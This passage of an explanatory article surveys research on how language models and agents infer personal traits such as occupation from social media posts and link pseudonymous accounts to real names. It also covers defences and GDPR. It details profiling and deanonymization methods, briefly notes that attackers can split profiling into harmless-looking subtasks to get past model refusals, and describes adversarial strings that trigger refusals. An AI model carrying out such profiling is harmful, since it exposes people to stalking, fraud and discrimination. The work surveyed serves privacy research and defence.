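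The classical methods should also have a full training set, and the researchers should report a learning curve, which shows accuracy for different numbers of training users. Pecher and colleagues started with ten examples and gradually increased the number to the whole data set. They repeated the fine-tuning 100 times at each size with different random choices, because a lucky set of examples can make a method look better than it is. They then looked for the number of labels the small model needs to beat the large one on average, and the number it needs to stay ahead after allowing for this variation. Allowing for variation typically doubled or tripled the number of labels needed. For occupations, such a curve might run from 50 users to 4,000, and would show both what a person with few labels can do and what the classical methods can do at their best.

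The comparison should be run with 50 tweets per user and again with each user's full history. Two thousand tweets contain about 30,000 words, which current language models can read at once. At least one classical method should use follow lists, since these gave the best results on the British data. The language models could reasonably be given labelled examples too, though these don't always help. Five examples raised the score of Sada and colleagues' model from 71.8% to 73.8% on the newsgroups but lowered it slightly on news topics.

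The users should be ordinary people who have stated their jobs in a survey, including some who don't mention their jobs in their bios, and they should have posted their tweets after the models' training data ends. The 2015 data set is unsuitable because its public release has word counts instead of the text a language model would need, and any of the original tweets still online may be in the models' training data.

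## What does the comparison show about privacy?

For privacy, the accuracy gap matters less than what each method requires to profile a stranger. Language models remove most of the requirements that made classical profiling laborious.

| Requirement | Classical profiler | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Users whose trait is known | About 4,150 for training in the 2015 study | None |
| Models | At least one for each trait | One for any trait that words can describe |
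| Possible answers | A fixed list | A list or free text |
| Text per user | About 2,080 tweets in the 2015 study | 50 tweets in the 2026 benchmark |

*A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) states that all methods before language models needed labelled examples from the same kind of text. That is slightly too strong, because Twopics needed none, though it returned interests rather than jobs.

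A test on American census records suggests that a model may lose little accuracy without labelled examples. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a few facts about a person, such as job, age and area, and asked it to infer another. On three of the five traits they tested (place of birth, income and gender), GPT-4 nearly matched a gradient boosting model they had trained on about 100,000 records. GPT-4 also inferred gender from tweets collected for a 2018 competition. It was right for about 90% of 1,900 users, while the best competitor, trained on 3,000 labelled users, had scored 82% on a different set of users.

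### Eight traits from Reddit comments

The main experiment by Staab and colleagues used 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, or about 11 comments each. The comments came from forums where users were likely to reveal personal traits. The researchers read the profiles themselves and recorded as many of eight traits as they could: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. They then asked nine language models to infer the same traits.

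GPT-4 did best. Its first guess matched the researchers' label 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three guesses did so 95.2% of the time. For occupation, its first guess matched 71.6% of the time. In one example from the paper, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the person lives in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

These percentages cover only traits that the researchers could find. They were reasonably certain of an occupation for just 74 of the 520 profiles, and GPT-4 got 53 of those right. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 found the job of about one user in ten, but not how often it would have been right about the others. Many of these jobs were also easy to find. The researchers rated 45 of their 79 occupation labels, including the less certain ones, at the lowest of five difficulty levels, which they illustrate with a user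 who writes that they are an entrepreneur.

GPT-4's savings in time and money were more striking than its accuracy. Two people spent about 112 hours in total labelling the profiles, which would cost roughly $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20, or less than four cents per profile. Staab and colleagues describe this as 240 times faster, but GPT-4 processed eight profiles at once. If it had processed them one at a time, it would have been about 30 times faster.

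### Synthetic users and profile-building agents

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and later studies have used newer models and more elaborate systems. Many of them use the SynthPAI data set, which Yukhymenko and colleagues created because publishing real profiles with sensitive labels would have raised legal and ethical problems. They invented 300 people, had language models play them in 103 discussion threads, and checked by hand which traits the resulting 7,823 comments revealed. They then tested 18 models on these comments and reached the same conclusions as the 2023 study, which had used real ones.

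The invented people are probably easier to profile than real ones, because the researchers told the models to write comments that strongly reflected each person's profile without stating the traits outright. Most people don't write with that aim, and many of their posts reveal nothing about their jobs.

*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* describes AutoProfiler, a system with one agent each for planning, collecting posts, extracting personal details and resolving contradictions. On SynthPAI, it identified occupation with 95.4% accuracy using GPT-4 and 97.5% using GPT-5. The simpler method of Staab and colleagues, which gives everything to one model at once, scored 73.9% and 78.2%.

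This advantage is doubtful. When Khan and colleagues ran both methods with GPT-4o, the simple one scored 88.7% over all eight traits and AutoProfiler scored 88.3%. They also tested how well both methods could infer just age and sex from the real comments of 208 Reddit users. AutoProfiler finished processing only 144 of these users. Among the 143 that every method could process, it scored 82.2% and the simple method scored 94.8%. Someone who wants to profile a stranger may therefore not need a complicated system.

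AutoProfiler shows how much profiling can reveal without a fixed list of traits. From the posts of 250 active Reddit users, it extracted an average of 86 details per person, including health problems and family conflicts. On Twitter data, it took about 30 seconds per user, compared with roughly an hour for a human, and cost $0.59 per user.

### Why a precise job matters more than a broad class

Information theory gives a way to measure how much a clue narrows the search for a person. If a share $p$ of people fit the clue, it supplies $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of information. Each bit halves the number of candidates. Picking out one person among eight billion takes

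$$\log_2(8{,}000{,}000{,}000) \approx 33 \text{ bits}$$

The average information in a list of classes is

$$H = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of people in class $i$. For the nine major groups in the 2015 sample, this comes to about 2.6 bits. Learning that someone is a professional supplies only 1.5 bits, because a third of the sample were professionals, while learning that someone works in sales supplies about 6.2. The 369 unit groups of the British classification could supply up to $\log_2 369 \approx 8.5$ bits on average, if they were all the same size.

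A prediction that may be wrong supplies less. By a result called Fano's inequality, the uncertainty that remains after a nine-class prediction with error rate $e$ is at most

$$e \log_2 \frac{1}{e} + (1-e) \log_2 \frac{1}{1-e} + e \log_2 8$$

The best 2015 classifier was wrong 47.3% of the time, so up to about 2.4 of the 2.6 bits of uncertainty about a user's occupation could remain after seeing its label. The label therefore supplied at least about 0.2 bits. It probably supplied more, but the exact amount depends on how the errors were distributed.

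A job is much more revealing when combined with other traits. Suppose the hypothetical nurse is a man in a town of 100,000 people. The shares below are invented but plausible.

| Clue | Share of remaining people who fit | Bits | People left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in the town | 1 in 80,000 | 16.3 | 100,000 |
| Is a nurse | 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 1,000 |
| Is in a given five-year age band | 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 100 |
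| Is a man | 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 10 |

One more detail, such as the ward or the dog's name, might identify him. If the profiler knew only that he was a professional, and a fifth of the town were professionals, the same clues about place and age would leave 2,000 people. About half of them would be men, so his gender would reduce the number only to 1,000. Gender narrows a group of nurses much more, because few nurses are men.

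Research on real populations supports this reasoning. Latanya Sweeney found that zip code, full birth date and gender were enough to single out 87% of Americans, a result cited in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026). But a full birth date is far more precise than an age. The day and month add about 8.5 bits to the year of birth, assuming birthdays are spread evenly over the year, and a language model usually can't infer them from ordinary posts.

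Ordinary accuracy scores ignore these differences. A model that infers only the country where someone lives may get the same credit as one that infers the street. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What Your Posts Reveal*, propose a score that takes precision into account:

$$\text{PES} = \frac{\sum_j g_j s_j}{\sum_j s_j}$$

For each trait $j$, $g_j$ is the precision of the inference, from 0 for a wrong answer to 1 for an exact one, and $s_j$ is the trait's sensitivity for that person, from 1 to 5. Suppose location has a sensitivity of 4 and job a sensitivity of 2. A model that infers the exact job but only a vague location ($g = 0.2$) scores (2 + 0.8) / 6 = 0.47, while one that infers the exact location but only a vague job scores (0.4 + 4) / 6 = 0.73. Both would score 100% if vague and exact correct answers counted equally.

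Peng and colleagues tested their own system, Argus, on text and images from 50 invented users. Argus scored 0.55, and the best alternative scored 0.44. When they removed the step that checks evidence, the share of correct answers rose but the exposure score fell. Of the traits the posts revealed, 63% could be inferred only by combining several posts. That figure reflects how the researchers designed the data, so it doesn't estimate how often this happens on real accounts.

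### From a profile to a name

Finding a person's name from their traits requires a second source that links the two, such as LinkedIn, where members list their jobs, employers and locations under their real names. The AutoProfiler researchers chose the ten Reddit users whose profiles seemed most identifying and searched LinkedIn for people who fit. They narrowed each search to fewer than five candidates. For one user, only one person matched on location, occupation, education and gender, and that person's age and language also fit.

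Lermen and colleagues tested the whole process on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of each user's posts to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, so it was right 90% of the time when it gave a name. It gave no name for most of the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

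In a larger test, they searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles. With settings that made 99% of its matches correct, their language model method found 45.1% of the people. A classical method, adapted from a well-known attack on anonymous film ratings, found 0.1%. It reduced each person to a fixed list of 332 attributes, such as cities, employers and programming languages. As with the rebuilt baselines in the 2026 benchmark, some of the gap may come from the adaptation.

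People who link to their LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide, and they probably reveal more in their posts than people who want to stay anonymous. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that this may inflate the share of users they found. They argue that the rate of wrong matches should still hold for other users.

However, the reliability of a match also depends on how many of the targets are in the second source at all. If $\pi$ is the share who are, then

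$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + \pi w + (1 - \pi) f}$$

where $r$ is the share of those people whom the method matches correctly, $w$ is the share whom it matches to someone else, and $f$ is the share of absent people to whom it wrongly assigns a match. Suppose $r$ is 45%, $w$ is 0.5% and $f$ is 1%. Precision is 99% if everyone is in the second source, 83% if a tenth are, and only 31% if one in a hundred are.

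An attacker can compensate by accepting only the most confident matches. In a test that linked older and newer Reddit comments by the same users, Lermen and colleagues report that their method could still find 9% of matchable users at 90% precision if only one user in 10,000 had a match. This would require no more than about one false match per million users who have no match. Their test had about 5,000 such users, too few to measure a rate that low. Even if none of the 5,000 were falsely matched, the true false-match rate could be as high as 0.06%, which would put precision below 2%.

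### Documented harm and feared harm

People have lost their anonymity this way even without language models. In 2006, two New York Times reporters identified Thelma Arnold, a widow in Georgia, from web searches that AOL had published under a number instead of her name. She had searched for local landscapers and for people with her surname.

Language models have since identified people whose names a publisher had tried to protect. Anthropic released partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on the 33 interviews that discussed past research and judged that it had identified nine of the scientists correctly, though they could not fully verify the matches. They did not publish the names.

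There is also evidence that profiles can make fraud more convincing. Lermen and colleagues cite an experiment by Fredrik Heiding and colleagues in which language model agents collected public information about people and used it to write deceptive emails. People clicked the links in these emails about as often as links in emails written by human experts. *Social-HUMINT* (2026) lists documented hostile campaigns that used information from social media. Attackers were collecting such information long before language models existed, so the list is better evidence of their motives than of automated inference.

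Other harms are plausible but remain predictions in these studies. Lermen and colleagues warn that governments could unmask dissidents and journalists, companies could connect forum posts to customer records, and stalkers could find their victims. An employer, landlord or insurer could also discriminate based on an inferred job or income. The hospital might dismiss the nurse for criticising it under a pseudonym.

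Wrong inferences can do harm too. If the Hacker News test had been a real attempt to expose anonymous critics, 25 uninvolved people would have been accused.

Researchers have given these risks relatively little attention. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences and found that 92% dealt with models that repeat their training data or with cryptographic protection of chats. Less than 8% covered inferring traits, gathering scattered facts about a person, or leaks through AI agents.

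### Rewriting posts before publishing them

The simplest defence is to remove names, places and other identifying words. Staab and colleagues used a commercial tool from Microsoft to do this, and GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from about 86% to 55%. The tool helped most where users had stated a trait openly. At the lowest difficulty level, accuracy fell from 85% to 44%, but at the highest it fell only from 69% to 62%, because the tool left slang and other indirect clues in place.

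Language models can do better by rewriting whole passages. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares several anonymization methods on SynthPAI and a set of Reddit-style answers. The table shows how often a language model could still infer the writer's occupation. The utility score combines measures of meaning, readability, invented content and word overlap with the original text, which scores 1.

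| Treatment | Occupation inferred, SynthPAI | Occupation inferred, Reddit-style answers | Utility, SynthPAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 57% | 1.00 |
| Paraphrasing | 70% | 51% | 0.53 |
| Masking names and places | 63% | 35% | 0.81 |
| Rewriting against a simulated attacker | 13% | 23% | 0.72 |
| IntentAnony | 34% | 20% | 0.92 |

Paraphrasing barely improved privacy on SynthPAI, since a paraphrase of "my night shift on the ward" still describes a hospital job. Rewriting against a simulated attacker works better because one model looks for revealing details and another changes them. IntentAnony, developed by Shen and colleagues, keeps details that seem necessary to the purpose of a post. Its utility score is high partly because it changes fewer words and the score rewards overlap with the original.

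*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* gives the rewriting model more guidance, including the most revealing words and the steps an attacker might follow. On synthetic comments, this reduced GPT-4o's accuracy across eight traits from 71% to 27–28%. A Llama 2 attacker's accuracy on occupation fell from 51% to 17%.

The same study tested a way to disrupt inference without rewriting the post. A program tries short strings of text until it finds one that makes a model refuse to infer traits, and the user adds that string to the post. Combined with rewriting, this reduced accuracy to below 5% on the open models tested. After a refusal, an attacker could still guess at random and be right about 13% to 16% of the time. The program needs the model's internal probabilities, so the researchers did not test it on GPT-4o or Gemini. A string that works on one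 model may fail on another, and an attacker who notices the string can delete it.

Users may not need to change everything they have written to make these inferences harder. Khan and colleagues built a system that traces each inference back to particular posts. For real Reddit users, it typically cited about 3% of the history, or roughly 12 to 14 comments for someone with 450. Removing these posts reduced successful inference much more than removing the same number of random posts. But the test covered only age and sex, and clues to a person's job may be spread across more posts. Deleting posts also doesn't remove copies that others have saved or the clues in the user's follow list.

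AI companies could make their models refuse to profile people. In 2023, the models that Staab and colleagues tested refused between 0% and 10.7% of requests, depending on the company. Refusals are hard to enforce because an attacker can divide the work into ordinary-looking tasks, such as summarising posts and comparing two descriptions.

### How well people judge what they reveal

People can't protect a trait if they don't notice that a post reveals it. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 American adults short texts from SynthPAI and asked them to rate, on a five-point scale, whether a language model could infer each of eight traits. On average, participants spotted the revealed trait 48% of the time. Random answers would have spotted it 40% of the time, because the researchers counted the top two ratings as a yes.

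Occupation was the hardest trait to spot. Only 21% of participants recognised when a text revealed it, compared with 67% for location. This result may not hold for other texts, since the study used only four per trait. In one occupation text, a taxi driver mentioned "driving them around", which participants may have read as doing friends a favour.

After learning which trait a text revealed, participants rewrote the text to try to hide it. They prevented the inference in 28% of cases, while ChatGPT did so in 50%. Rescriber, a tool designed to remove personal information, succeeded in 24% when it replaced details with placeholders and 12% when it made them more general. Those two figures cover only the texts in which the tool found something to change.

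The researchers examined 124 of the participants' rewrites to see which strategies worked. Paraphrasing was the most common but succeeded only 37% of the time. Deleting details worked in 63% of cases, making them more general in 67% and adding ambiguity in 71%. These rates are useful only for comparing strategies, because Wang and colleagues had chosen about equal numbers of successful and unsuccessful rewrites. For example, one participant paraphrased the taxi driver's text to say that the writer gave people rides, which still pointed to the job, while ChatGPT removed the reference to driving.

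Real users may do better because they know their own lives and may care more about protecting their privacy, or worse because nobody tells them which trait a post reveals. In the study, 28% of participants were not at all concerned about any of the four inferences they saw.

### How European law treats inferred traits

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers inferred traits as well as stated ones. It defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". If someone could identify the person behind an account, the inference that this person is a nurse is therefore personal data, even if it is wrong. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as work performance, economic situation or health.

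The GDPR allows profiling, but whoever does it needs a legal basis, must usually inform the people concerned, and in many cases must let them object. These duties apply even if the posts are public. Stricter rules protect information about health, religion, politics, union membership and sexual orientation. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that these rules also apply to information that reveals such traits indirectly. Occupation is not on the protected list, but a job such as priest or union organiser can reveal a person's religion or union membership.

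The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone, such as refusing a loan. In 2023, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A company that sold scores based on inferred jobs might therefore be responsible for how lenders used them.

The law offers less protection against private individuals. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, which may include profiling an acquaintance, though generally not publishing the results. Even when the law applies, regulators have to find out who did the profiling, which is difficult if that person used public posts and a language model on a home computer.
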